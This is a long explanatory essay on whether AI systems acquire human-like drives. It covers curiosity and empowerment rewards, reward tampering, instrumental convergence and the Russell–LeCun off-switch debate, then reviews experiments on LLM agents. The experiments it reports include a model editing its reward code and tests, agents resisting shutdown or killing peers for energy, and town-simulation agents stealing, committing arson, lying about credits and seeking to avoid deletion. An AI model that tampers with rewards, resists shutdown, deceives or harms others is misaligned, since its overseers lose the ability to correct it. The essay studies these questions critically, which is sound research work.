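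Rewarding surprise works poorly in a world that contains real randomness, because random events stay surprising however much an agent learns. An agent whose model correctly gives each side of a fair coin a probability of 0.5 still receives a reward of 0.69 for every toss. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, and Burda and colleagues tested it with agents trained to find a goal in a maze of nine rooms. A reward at the goal was never enough by itself for the agents to learn the task, but with curiosity added they typically learned to reach the goal every time. When the maze also contained a television, and the agents had an action that changed its channel at random, they learned drastically more slowly, though some eventually reached the goal consistently.

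An older idea, which the German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991, is to reward learning progress instead of surprise. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) gives the formula:

reward = ln p(event, after learning from it) − ln p(event, before)

If a door always opens onto a garden and the model raises its probability for the garden from 0.5 to 0.8, the agent gets a reward of 0.47. The agent gets no reward for a coin toss once the model has settled on 0.5, because there is nothing more to learn.

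In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) compared several kinds of curiosity in Mountain Car, a simulation of a car in a valley. In one version, they added a control that froze the car and replaced what the agent observed with random numbers. The table shows how much of the range of positions and speeds three of the agents explored.

| Reward for | Without the noise control | With it |
|---|---|---|
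| Prediction error, as in one of Burda's versions | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| Disagreement between several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |

The agent driven by plain surprise nearly stopped exploring once it could make noise. Disagreement between models is a more robust drive, because the models all learn to predict the average of the noise and so come to agree. Noise harmed the agent driven by learning progress the least, but that agent did worst of the three when there was no noise. Few real environments are predictable, but an engineer who knows that theirs is may do better with plain surprise.

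*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) identifies four ingredients of artificial curiosity: a predictive model of the surroundings that can learn, updates to that model as the agent acts, a reward for the model's improvement, and actions chosen to earn that reward. An LLM that only samples more varied answers doesn't meet this standard. An LLM can learn from the text in its context, but *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* argues that its prediction errors do not in general measure learning progress. Measuring progress would require testing the model on an event it has already seen.

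### Keeping options open

Most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even if they have no bottle to open. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, use this example to introduce a drive that Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv had defined in 2005. An agent's empowerment in a state s is

max [H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)]

where A is the agent's next action or series of actions, S′ is the state that results, and H measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is large if the agent could end up in many different states. The second is large if it can't tell which of them a given action will produce. The maximum is over all possible ways of choosing actions, because empowerment depends on what the agent could do, whether or not it ever does it.

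An agent on a grid can stay where it is or move one square in any of four directions. In the open it can reach five squares, so its empowerment over one move is log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits. In a corner it can reach three, which gives 1.6 bits, and in a locked cell one square wide it has no empowerment. It also has none if every action lands it on a random square, because its choice then has no effect on where it ends up. A noisy television therefore doesn't attract this agent. The agent also has no need to explore, which is why Salge and colleagues recommend empowerment as a complement to curiosity.

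In simple experiments, the drive has produced rather tame behaviour. The agents in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (2020) learned to keep a ball in the middle of a box and to balance a pendulum upright, because they could most easily reach other positions from there. In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (2022), Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues put an empowerment-seeking agent into a building with four rooms and a source of food in each. It went back and forth between the middle of a room and the food, and visited little of the rest of the building.

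The settings probably explain much of this tameness. A pendulum offers few options, but in a larger world an agent can nearly always find more. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) presents empowerment as a way to unify drives as different as accumulating money, becoming a gang leader and staying healthy. Salge and colleagues add that having no empowerment is equivalent to death, so the drive automatically includes an aversion to dying.

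In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) estimated the empowerment of language models as they used copies of real websites, but did not reward the models for it. On a shop's administration site, a model had to find a username and password on a hidden page before it could start work. GPT-4o logged in on 137 of 182 attempts when it could remember its previous step. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.27 bits for typing valid login details and −0.09 for typing invalid ones. (Real empowerment can't be negative, but the estimates can.) A machine rewarded for empowerment would therefore have a reason to collect passwords whether or not its task required them.

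An agent can also score high on empowerment without doing anything useful. One of the Qwen models did badly on tasks in a copy of Reddit but scored well on empowerment, because in 40% of its runs it left the copy for outside websites such as the real Reddit. In a customer-service test where every model nearly always failed, smaller models scored higher on empowerment than larger ones because their invalid commands produced many different error messages.

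The formula can also measure someone else's options. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) defines it for a person whose surroundings include a robot, so the score depends on what the person can bring about. This would remove the robot's direct incentive to increase its own options, but an engineer would still need an estimate that counts useful options and ignores error messages.

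### LeCun's hard-wired costs

Yann LeCun, a French-American computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, has proposed a place for drives in a larger machine. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) he keeps them separate from everything the machine learns. A fixed module, the intrinsic cost, calculates the machine's discomfort from its state, and training can't change this module. Discomfort might fall when the battery is full, when a legged robot stands up, or when people nearby seem happy. The machine would act by repeating four steps:

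1. It proposes a series of actions.
2. A learned model of the world predicts the states that would follow.
3. The intrinsic cost module scores these states, and a learned critic estimates how much discomfort would come later.
4. The machine adjusts the actions to make the total as low as possible, carries out the first of them and starts again.

The machine becomes more skilled as its world model and critic learn from experience, while its drives stay as the builder wrote them. This resembles Byrnes's division of the brain into learning and steering subsystems. One advantage is that an engineer could read the machine's basic drives in its code, which nobody can do for motives that emerge when a network learns from examples.

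Even if the machine cannot change its costs, it may still be able to reduce their influence. It adds the costs up using weights, which another module, the configurator, sets to suit the task. A configurator that learns might learn to set a weight close to zero when the cost gets in the way of the task, because more gets done that way.

LeCun's proposal for a fixed module also does not solve the symbol grounding problem that Byrnes tries to solve for admiration. A programmer can refer to a battery gauge in advance, but not to whatever pattern in the world model will come to represent a happy person.

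Mineault and colleagues suggest that builders might not have to invent such costs. They list a proposal to infer the brain's own reward functions by combining several methods, including training networks on the same tasks as animals, working backwards from behaviour to the rewards that would explain it, and comparing species. Someone would still have to choose which of the brain's rewards to copy.

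### Taking the signal instead of the food

An agent's reward depends on measurements, and changing a measurement may be easier than changing what it measures. In 1954 the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would repeatedly press a lever to send a current into certain parts of their own brains, although the current met no bodily need.

In 2017, Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind built a simple simulation in which an agent looked after a small garden on a grid and earned a reward for each tomato that appeared to have water. The garden also contained a bucket, and if the agent stepped onto the bucket's square, every tomato appeared to have water. Two standard learning algorithms learned to use the bucket and collected high rewards while the tomatoes dried out. This is a form of reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that produces its reward.

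In 2024 Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic reported training a language model on a series of tasks that rewarded cheating, from flattering a user to altering a checklist. They then gave it a task in which it could edit the code that calculated its reward. It edited that code to raise its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in 7 of these it also altered the tests that might have revealed the change. A model without the earlier training never edited its reward code in 100,000 trials. The rate was low, but nobody had trained the model to edit its reward, so it must have generalised from lesser forms of cheating.

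Giving a drive a set level does not stop an agent from tampering with its own sensors. Suppose a robot with the hunger drive from Keramati and Gutkin's model is six units short of energy. It can recharge by six units or reset its energy gauge. Either action lowers the measured drive, D, from 36 to 0 and earns a reward of 36, but resetting the gauge is quicker. The robot would then have no measured need to recharge, and its battery would run out.

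Animals face a milder version of the problem because they have to judge food before they have digested it. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals estimate its value from taste and smell, which would explain why they seek out saccharin, a sweetener without calories. To simulate overeating, the researchers also gave the agent a constant bonus for very tasty food, on top of the fall in D. Suppose the bonus is 9 and each bite is worth one unit. An agent already at the set level earns 9 − 1 = 8 for its next bite, then 6, 4 and 2 for the following three, and nothing for the fifth. It overeats by only about four units because the penalty for overshooting grows with each bite while the bonus stays the same. The set level limits the damage from a faulty signal here, which it couldn't do for the robot with the false gauge.

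### More and more of one thing

Telling a machine to stop at a set level is different from building that level into its reward. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave two small language models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the simple task of keeping one or more quantities close to their targets. Each quantity drifted up or down at random. At every step the model chose how much to consume, which raised the quantity. If the quantity was already too high, the model only had to wait. With one quantity, both models mostly kept it close to the target.

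When told to keep two quantities within a narrow band, both models sometimes drove one far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini did well for about 40 steps, then let one quantity rise until it was 227 units too high after 100 steps. In another of its runs, a quantity finished almost 11,000 units too high. Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose these runs to illustrate the failures and do not report how often such failures happened.

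Another test had no targets. The models divided ten units per step between two totals with diminishing returns, so it was best to keep them balanced. In one run Claude 3.5 Haiku started with 3 and 7, but from the eleventh step it put all ten units into the first total. It finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. A hint that balance was necessary improved the results but did not prevent such failures.

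Pihlakas and Kuriakose suspect that the way developers combine rewards in training may be part of the cause. If the combined reward is the sum of two totals, 1,076 and 154 give 1,230, the same as 615 and 615, so a model isn't penalised for neglecting one. If it is the sum of their natural logarithms, the uneven pair gives a reward of 12.0 and the even pair 12.8. Training with logarithmic rewards might teach models to keep a balance, but this is still a hypothesis.

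They conclude that the models behave like runaway optimisers. That describes the results well, but the models may instead have been continuing the pattern of their own earlier answers, an explanation they also consider. In the run that ended near 11,000, GPT-4o mini consumed 15 units, then 20, 25, 30 and 35, and towards the end 310, 315, 320 and 325. In the run that ended at 227, it counted down from 10 to 9, 8 and 7 when the right answer was zero every time. A text predictor might well continue either series, but an agent with an insatiable appetite would have no reason to count down. The models didn't need to see their earlier answers to do the task, so researchers could hide those answers and check whether the failure disappears. The failure would be just as bad under either explanation for anyone who relied on such a model to control a pump, but it is weak evidence that the model had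 a drive for more.

### What a set level prevents

A set level directly discourages runaway consumption if it is part of the reward from which an agent learns. With the constants used above and no other need, Keramati and Gutkin's formula would give an agent already 227 units over the target a reward of −455 for consuming one more. A set level also penalises neglect of any one need, because the need furthest from its set level has the most effect on D.

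Hunger can also do a little to draw an agent away from a noisy television, provided the agent looks far enough ahead. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues built an agent that had no set level to maintain but had to eat to stay active. They rewarded it for varied actions and, in some versions, for unpredictable results. In one room, they made the agent move at random. Versions rewarded more for unpredictability spent more time there, but they spent less if they gave more weight to the future, because they could not count on reaching food from that room.

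Stockpiling is harder to prevent than overeating because the formula penalizes the agent for having too much food in its stomach but not for storing too much. An agent that expects to be hungry later can gain from storing food and keeping others from taking it, even if it never eats more than it needs.

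## Would a machine without human instincts act as if it had them?

An agent that hoards food because it expects to be hungry is acting on a drive that somebody programmed, but Burda's curious agents learned to avoid dying without any drive to survive. Researchers disagree about how general this is. Some think a machine will have no greed or fear of death unless somebody builds them in, while others think almost any goal would give a capable machine reason to behave as if it had both.

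### The case for leaving the drives out

*Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American article by the neuroscientist Tony Zador and Yann LeCun, argues that people associate intelligence with dominance because our primate ancestors needed intelligence to achieve dominance. Natural selection built drives to survive and reproduce into even the simplest nervous systems, and intelligence spread because it served those drives. AI systems have no such history, they argue, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people give them. The urge to dominate varies even among intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males often fight over mates.

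The psychologist Pinker makes the same distinction in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." Jeff Hawkins, an inventor and brain researcher, wants to build machines on the principles of the neocortex. In *A New Theory of Intelligence*, Chace quotes Hawkins's claim that such machines will lack human-like drives "unless we purposely put them there". In Byrnes's terms, Hawkins would copy the learning subsystem and leave out most of the steering subsystem.

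Eric Drexler, an American engineer, argues in *The Resource Frame* that training selects for different things than evolution does. An animal that fails to keep itself alive leaves no more descendants, so survival has shaped everything animals can do. Training keeps whatever parameters reduce errors on a task, whether or not they help the system persist. A company may start dozens of copies of a model for one job and discard them an hour later. Drexler therefore expects AI systems to apply their intelligence when someone asks, without lasting goals of their own. He makes a partial exception for language models, which learn from the writing of people who wanted to live and can reproduce that pattern.

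These points are a good answer to anyone who thinks an intelligent machine must have a primate's ambition, but the best-known argument for worrying about machines doesn't depend on instincts of any kind.

### Survival as a means

The American computer scientist Omohundro (2008) argues in *The Basic AI Drives* that, without careful design, a chess-playing robot would resist anyone who tried to turn it off, because it could not play chess while off. It would also copy itself onto other machines and take resources without regard for anyone's safety. He calls such tendencies drives, by which he means that they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. They are instrumental goals, or means to some other end, rather than drives like hunger. Nick Bostrom, who later gave the argument its usual name, instrumental convergence, disliked the word "drive" for this reason. He pointed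 out that most people file tax returns, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

For example, suppose a machine has one task, worth 1 if it finishes and 0 if it doesn't. There is a 20% chance that someone will switch it off first. The machine can prevent this, but doing so subtracts 0.05, perhaps for the time or electricity used.

- If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.80.
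- If it disables the switch, it can expect 1 − 0.05 = 0.95.

A machine that chooses the option with the larger number disables the switch. The calculation includes no wish to live, and the task could be playing chess, fetching coffee or curing a disease. Disabling the switch scores higher whenever the chance of shutdown multiplied by the value of the task is greater than the value lost by disabling it, which here means any chance of shutdown above 5%.

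The same calculation applies if engineers plan to change the machine's goal, because the original task would go undone just as surely. In his *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro imagines a book-loving agent that an arsonist persuades to burn books. That would be a disaster by the agent's present standards, so it has reason to guard its goal. The machine also has reason to acquire resources. If a second computer would raise the chance of success from 80% to 90% and costs 0.05 to obtain, the machine gains by obtaining it. Nothing in the calculation distinguishes buying the computer from stealing it.

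This reasoning accounts for some human drives better than others. It gives a machine reason to survive, to accumulate resources, and to be curious about anything that bears on its task. It also gives a machine reason to seek people's approval, but only while it depends on them. It gives no reason for compassion or attachment, so the drives it accounts for are roughly the selfish ones.

Omohundro thinks the argument covers sufficiently advanced systems of any design, but this requires another step. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever, using up fuel without ever being better off. According to a theorem in economics, an agent can rule out such losses only by acting as if it gave every outcome a number and chose the action with the highest average. Omohundro expects a self-modifying machine to remove its inconsistencies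 and become an agent of this kind.

That step is weaker than the chess example. A machine that nobody exploits loses little by being somewhat inconsistent, and it might have no reason to fix the inconsistency. The theorem also assumes that an agent can rank every pair of outcomes. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026), which defends a version of Omohundro's argument, acknowledges that a leading proposal for machines that accept shutdown rejects this assumption. The proposal would deliberately leave some pairs unranked, so that the sum above could not be done.

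### The coffee robot

LeCun and Zador's article led to a long exchange on Facebook, preserved in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, described a toy problem in which a robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The robot's best plan includes pressing the button, however small the risk that the human will switch it off. Russell said this was a simple mathematical observation, and that adding hatred or a survival instinct would be irrelevant.

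LeCun had several replies, which we can check with the sum. He said that the robot's self-preservation disappears once it has delivered the coffee. That is correct for a task that ends, because disabling the switch afterwards would lose 0.05 and gain nothing. It isn't correct for a goal that is never complete, such as making as much money as possible on the stock market, which was another participant's example.

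He also said that only a very stupid designer would leave out safeguards. With a penalty of 0.20 for touching the switch, disabling it is worth 0.75 and leaving it alone is worth 0.80, so the robot leaves it alone. But the penalty covers only what the designer thought of, and a robot could copy itself to another computer without being penalised. Omohundro had warned in 2008 that a capable machine would treat any barrier as a problem to solve.

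LeCun answered that people can add terms to a machine's objective when problems appear, as Facebook did when it stopped maximising clicks. Russell thought the example supported him, because a large company had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people. Both have a point. Facebook could correct its mistake because the software could not resist. If a machine plans ahead, adding a term changes its goal, and the original goal gives it a reason to prevent that change. Corrections are therefore most reliable while the machine is too weak or too short-sighted to interfere.

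Zador objected that a robot that attacks people can expect them to fight back, perhaps with robots built for the purpose, so killing them is unlikely to be the best way to get coffee. Suppose an attempt to disable the switch fails one time in five, and people always switch off a robot they catch trying. The attempt is then worth 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75, and the robot does better to comply. This risk restrains machines that people can beat, but the restraint weakens as the machines become harder to beat.

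Russell's remedy was to stop giving machines fixed objectives. Suppose the robot isn't sure that its task is a good one, and believes that people will switch it off only if the task would do harm, which is worth −1. Leaving the switch alone is still worth 0.80, since people will prevent the harm. Disabling it is now worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) − 0.05 = 0.55. The robot therefore has a reason to keep its off switch working, as long as it believes that people use the switch wisely.

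By the end, the two sides agreed on more than their tone suggested. LeCun accepted that nobody can foresee all the consequences of an objective and that objectives must be open to revision. He rejected the idea that people might accidentally build something both powerful and impossible to correct. He also said that existing systems only carried out what they had learned in training and did not pursue an objective on their own. That was a fair description in 2019. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) notes that developers have since given language models tools and long tasks, and that some models have interfered with shutdown in tests. Russell's argument would also apply directly to LeCun's own 2022 design, which chooses actions by predicting their cost.

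### How many goals favour staying on?

Russell's robot shows that one goal can lead to resistance. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a theorem about how common such goals are. Its logic is easiest to see with an agent at a fork in a corridor, where the left branch leads to shutdown and the right branch leads to a hall with three rooms. The agent can settle in any of the rooms, and it cares only about where it ends up.

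The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the four endings in 24 orders. Shutdown has the highest reward in six of them. In the other 18, or 75%, the best plan is to go right and stay on. With 99 rooms, the share would be 99%. The theorem generalises this count to environments with the right symmetries, where keeping a range of options open is optimal for most reward functions. Turner's group showed that many environments with a risk of shutdown have these symmetries.

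"Most" here refers to a count of possible reward functions, and "optimal" to an agent that always finds the best plan. Developers choose rewards deliberately. If they reward an agent for accepting shutdown, they have picked one of the six orders, and the 18 others don't matter. Clark describes a 2022 paper by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli that extends the result to many imperfect decision-makers, as long as a change of goal can redirect them. In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár considered agents that learn their goals in training. If training never involved shutdown, many different goals fit the training equally well, and they argued that an agent with one of these goals is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their argument is also mathematical rather than experimental, and it assumes that the agent has learned a goal at all.

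Turner, writing as TurnTrout, later complained in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* that both sides of the Facebook debate had missed the real question. He thought they should have discussed how probable it is that seeking power is optimal, or that an agent learns to seek it, given the goals people are likely to give machines. The theorems can't determine that probability, because it depends on how developers choose and train goals.

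The philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also starts from randomly chosen desires and gets a weaker result. He finds that rational agents with such desires are biased towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping their present desires and, as Clark reports, towards having more choices later. He finds no bias towards survival, and on his analysis we should think such an agent no more likely than not to act to preserve itself.

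The two results differ partly because they count outcomes differently. In the corridor, shutdown is a single ending, but the world can go on in many ways after a machine stops. If the left branch also led to three endings, such as three different successors taking over, only half of the orders would favour staying on. An agent with random desires may care about many things that do not require its presence.

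Gallow's result is a good reason to doubt that every intelligent mind would try to survive. It is less reassuring about the machines people build, because customers want a machine that does a job rather than one with random desires, and most jobs require the machine to keep running until they are done. Clark similarly replies that the goal itself gives the machine a reason to persist, and concedes that this shows the direction of the incentive but not that it is strong.

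### Goals that are about the distant future

Byrnes accepts instrumental convergence for a machine that has preferences about the distant future, but not for every motivation. A person can want a cure for a disease to exist in twenty years and also want to be honest in the conversation she is having now. Wanting the cure gives her a reason to stay alive and raise money. Her wish to be honest is about how she acts, so she can satisfy it fully even on the last day of her life. Similarly, a machine that wanted to do whatever its supervisor would like at that moment would have no reason to disable a switch that the supervisor wants to use.

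How far ahead an agent looks affects its behaviour even if it has only one goal. Suppose coffee delivered now is worth 1 to the agent, and each step of delay cuts that value by 10%. Coffee due in 50 steps is then worth 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, and a 20% risk of losing it lowers its expected value by only about 0.001. The agent won't give up 0.05 of value to remove that risk, but it also has little reason to start on the coffee. In general, the short-sightedness that makes such machines safe also makes them bad at long projects.

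Drexler puts a similar condition on the argument. He says it is correct for systems that act on final goals rather than merely reason about them, and that many writers forget this condition. Training a system to win at chess does not by itself give it the goal of playing often, or at all. If its goal is only to win the present game, being shut down between games does not interfere with that goal. Omohundro's robot is dangerous because it values all the chess it could ever play. Omohundro gave no reason why training would produce that goal rather than the goal of winning only the present game.

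Drexler also thinks the pessimist must show that every sufficiently capable AI becomes dangerous, while he needs only one design that doesn't. This is too generous to his own side, because one safe design shows only that people could avoid the danger, and a single company that builds a dangerous one may be enough to cause it. Byrnes's example of someone with ordinary, mixed motives is a novelist halfway through a masterpiece, who would refuse brain surgery that removed the desire to write. Having many other motives doesn't stop a strong long-term desire from making someone resist its removal.

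### How to tell a survival drive from a reason to survive

A machine that resists shutdown may have a survival drive, or it may only be making sure it can do its task. LeCun's remark about the delivered coffee suggests a test. The table gives the value of allowing and of preventing a shutdown that will happen unless the machine prevents it. Preventing the shutdown subtracts 0.05, and the survival drive adds 0.10 if the machine stays on.

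| Situation | Task only: allow / prevent | Task and survival drive: allow / prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Task unfinished | 0 / 0.95 | 0 / 1.05 |
| Task finished | 1 / 0.95 | 1 / 1.05 |
| Another machine will finish the task | 1 / 0.95 | 1 / 1.05 |

Both machines resist shutdown while the task is unfinished, so threatening them mid-task can't tell them apart. Once the task is done, or others are sure to finish it, the machine without the drive has no reason to resist. It would be indifferent if preventing shutdown carried no penalty, but since there is a penalty, it allows the shutdown. The machine with the drive still resists. Experimenters could measure the drive by raising the penalty until that machine stops resisting, which in this case would happen at 0.10.

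Real tests would be less clear-cut. A machine that estimates only a 90% chance that it has finished gains 0.10 by staying on to check and, if necessary, complete the job, the same amount it gained from the survival drive. A machine may also expect further tasks or have a goal that never ends. Experimenters would have to give the machine a task whose end it could not mistake, and no reason to expect another.

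Language models may resist shutdown for a third reason. A model trained on thousands of stories about doomed computers may simply be continuing the story. Drexler expects such learned patterns to depend on context. An experimenter could therefore keep the incentives the same and change the wording, for instance by replacing a dramatic farewell with a dull maintenance notice. If the resistance disappears, imitation is the better explanation.

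The answer would affect what engineers do. Chin points out that an inner motive would require restraining the machine's internal state, whereas an incentive requires changing its goals, information, permitted actions or supervision. The coffee robot has no survival drive, so trying to delete one would have no effect.

### Could competition breed a survival drive?

Zador and LeCun's argument depends on AI systems not being subject to natural selection. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, thinks they are. Boudry and Friederich summarise his view in *The Selfish Machine*: AI systems will evolve by natural selection and so acquire instinctive drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources. In a shorter essay with the same title, Boudry writes that Hendrycks sees this process already under way in the competition among companies and armed forces.

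Selection requires variation, inheritance and unequal rates of copying, but nobody has to intend the result. Suppose 1% of the AI agents in use are hard to remove, perhaps because they make themselves essential to other software. Each month, users delete 5% of these and 20% of the rest, and copies of the survivors replace the deleted agents. The ratio of hard-to-remove agents to the rest then grows by a factor of 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, every month. Hard-to-remove agents make up 7% of the total after a year and 83% after three years.

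The weak point is the assumption that new copies are made from the agents that survive. Companies normally install new copies from a master file, which doesn't change when one agent avoids deletion. Boudry raises this objection in *What Does AI Want?* A gene has something like interests because its effects influence how common it becomes. Once a company has deployed a language model, the model's future spread doesn't depend on how well it deceives anyone.

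Drexler thinks domestic animals are a better comparison. Breeders selected cattle for docility and milk, which produced an animal that depends on people to manage it. He doesn't find this entirely comforting, because selection for pleasing people has already produced social media that people find hard to stop using. A company may also find it hard to withdraw a model that users love, in which case the model's popularity helps it survive without the model having any drive to survive.

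The critics have the stronger argument as long as people decide which agents are copied, as they do now. But if agents could earn money, rent their own computers and start new copies of themselves, those that did so most persistently would become more common. Selection would then favour survival for its own sake, even in agents whose only original goal was to fetch the coffee.

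## Do today's AI agents show human-like drives?

Nobody has bred language models for survival, so any tendency to stay alive must come from somewhere else. Since 2024, researchers have tested how models respond to danger in simulated worlds and staged emergencies. Some models have killed other agents for energy or abandoned a task to avoid dying. Others have given their energy away, and some have starved despite being prompted to survive.

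### Life on a grid

Sugarscape is a simulation from the 1990s in which simple programs move around a grid, gather sugar and die if they run out. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, built a version in which a language model controls each agent. An agent uses one unit of energy per step when it stands still and two when it moves. It gains 50 units when it reaches a food source, can use 150 to reproduce, and dies if it runs out. Agents can also send messages to their neighbours, give them energy, or kill them and take their energy.

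The prompt listed these rules but gave the agents no goal, such as eating, reproducing or staying alive. At each step the model received information about its agent's energy level, age, descendants and surroundings, described its "thoughts and feelings", and chose an action.

The agents foraged well anyway. One running on GPT-4.1 reached nearly 3,000 units in 200 steps. GPT-4o mini agents reproduced so readily that their number grew exponentially. Masumori and Ikegami take this as a sign of an intrinsic drive to reproduce, but the evidence is weak. The prompt offered reproduction as one of a handful of actions, so an agent choosing at random would also sometimes reproduce if it had enough energy.

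Differences between models appeared when the researchers limited the population to 60 and allowed sharing and killing. GPT-4.1 mini agents settled down once they had plenty of energy, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring.

### Scarcity and poison

Two further experiments put survival directly at stake. In one, two agents stood side by side with 20 units each and no food anywhere. An agent that killed the other could survive roughly 20 more steps by standing still, but no longer than that unless help arrived.

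In the other experiment, the prompt told an agent to collect a treasure to the north within 20 steps. One version had a safe route. In the other, the route crossed a poisoned area, and the prompt warned that an agent stepping there would die soon. The table shows the share of trials in which each model attacked, shared energy or followed the instruction.

| Model | Attacked | Shared | Obeyed, safe route | Obeyed, poisoned route |
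|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 100% | 83% |

Every figure is a multiple of one-sixth, and the paper's standard deviations also fit six trials per model. So 83% means five trials out of six, and the drop for GPT-4o mini on the poisoned route is a difference of one trial. The fall from 100% to 33% highlighted in the paper's abstract occurred in three of the eight models, and another three always obeyed.

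The results look more like separate learned responses to separate kinds of scene than a single survival drive. If one drive explained both results, the models that killed should also have avoided the poison. GPT-4o did both, but Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked to stay alive in half its trials and walked into the poison for treasure every time. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in five trials out of six but usually refused to enter the poison. Haiku might have a survival drive that a reluctance to harm others holds in check, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's behaviour is harder to explain that way.

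Another problem with the poison test is that the prompt didn't specify whether an agent would live long enough to reach the treasure. The three models that always obeyed got only about half as far as they did on the safe route, which is consistent with their dying on the way. A model that expected to die before reaching the treasure had no reason to enter the poison, even if it cared only about the task. GPT-4o averaged 11 hesitant moves near the poison, compared with 1.2 for GPT-4.1. GPT-4o's hesitation could reflect fear of death or doubt about whether the task was possible.

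In Masumori and Ikegami's study, one agent told its victim, "I am forced to attack due to my low energy. No hard feelings." They think the behaviour comes from human writing, which is full of reasoning about survival. They describe their results as evidence of genuine survival instincts, but leave open whether the models form goals or only match patterns.

### A town with needs

A larger experiment attracted much more attention. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reported in September 2026 on Emergence World, a simulated town built by the New York company Emergence AI. The company's own account, *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), shows that the researchers wrote drives into the prompt, so the experiment did not test agents without drives. Each agent had four needs (knowledge, self-care, energy and influence), with levels from 0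 to 100. The researchers warned each agent in capital letters that it would die if its energy reached zero, and told it that its ultimate goal was to live, explore and thrive.

Agents needed credits to recharge their energy. They could win credits by presenting their achievements to the others, ask for them, or steal them. The researchers ran five copies of the town for 15 days, each with the same ten characters. In four of the copies, a single model controlled all ten agents. The crime counts cover punches, thefts and arson, and come from *Grok-powered AI society collapsed in 4 days in experiment by Emergence AI* (Donmez, 2026).

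| Model | Crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0, after about four days |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 | 0, within a week |

The GPT-5 mini agents provide the most useful result on drives. They were warned that they could die and told to live, but they still failed to do what survival required, as Euronews (2026) also reported. A survival drive in every language model, as Masumori and Ikegami's explanation would suggest, should have appeared here if anywhere. The agents that did survive may simply have been better at following the prompt.

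The prompt also helps explain the violence. It listed punching and intimidating others among the ways to raise influence, but added that physical violence was criminal. One character's role was to manufacture conflict, and another's was to gather secrets and take what it could. These instructions don't fully explain the violence, because models responded to them very differently. The character Kade, whose role was to take risks, broke the rules in 3.6% of its actions when Grok controlled it and in none when Claude controlled it in the all-Claude town.

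According to Live Science, the researchers think the agents turned to crime because they had plenty of time to develop distinct personalities. That explanation doesn't fit the Grok town, where agents threw the first punches within hours and five had broken the rules by the end of the first day.

Experience did affect Kade's behaviour in the fifth town, where Claude, Gemini, Grok and GPT-5 mini each controlled some of the agents. After a Gemini agent burned down Kade's home, Kade threatened that agent once and stole from it twice. These were the only three violations by the town's two Claude agents in 8,168 actions, so Donmez's report that Claude agents there took up theft and coercion is accurate but easy to misread. Two of the Gemini agents committed 216 of the town's 237 violations.

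Claude's agents did less admirably on honesty. In the all-Claude town, Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 messages in which an agent falsely claimed to have no credits, often adding that it was about to shut down. That was the highest count in any town, though the same plea sent to five agents counted five times. Lying to get energy fits a survival drive, but Donmez describes an agent called Mira that voted for its own removal after concluding that it had become a source of instability. Either behaviour could come from an agent that was working out what its character would do.

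Emergence released a second edition in September 2026, with seven towns, a 16-day run and staged shocks such as phishing attacks. Barkley (2026, *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*) reports that the agents explored ways to survive deletion when they believed humans might end the experiment. If their prompt still gave living as the ultimate goal, they were following instructions.

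### Scores for three motives

In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models more systematically, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They used two tests for each motive, scored from 0 to 1.

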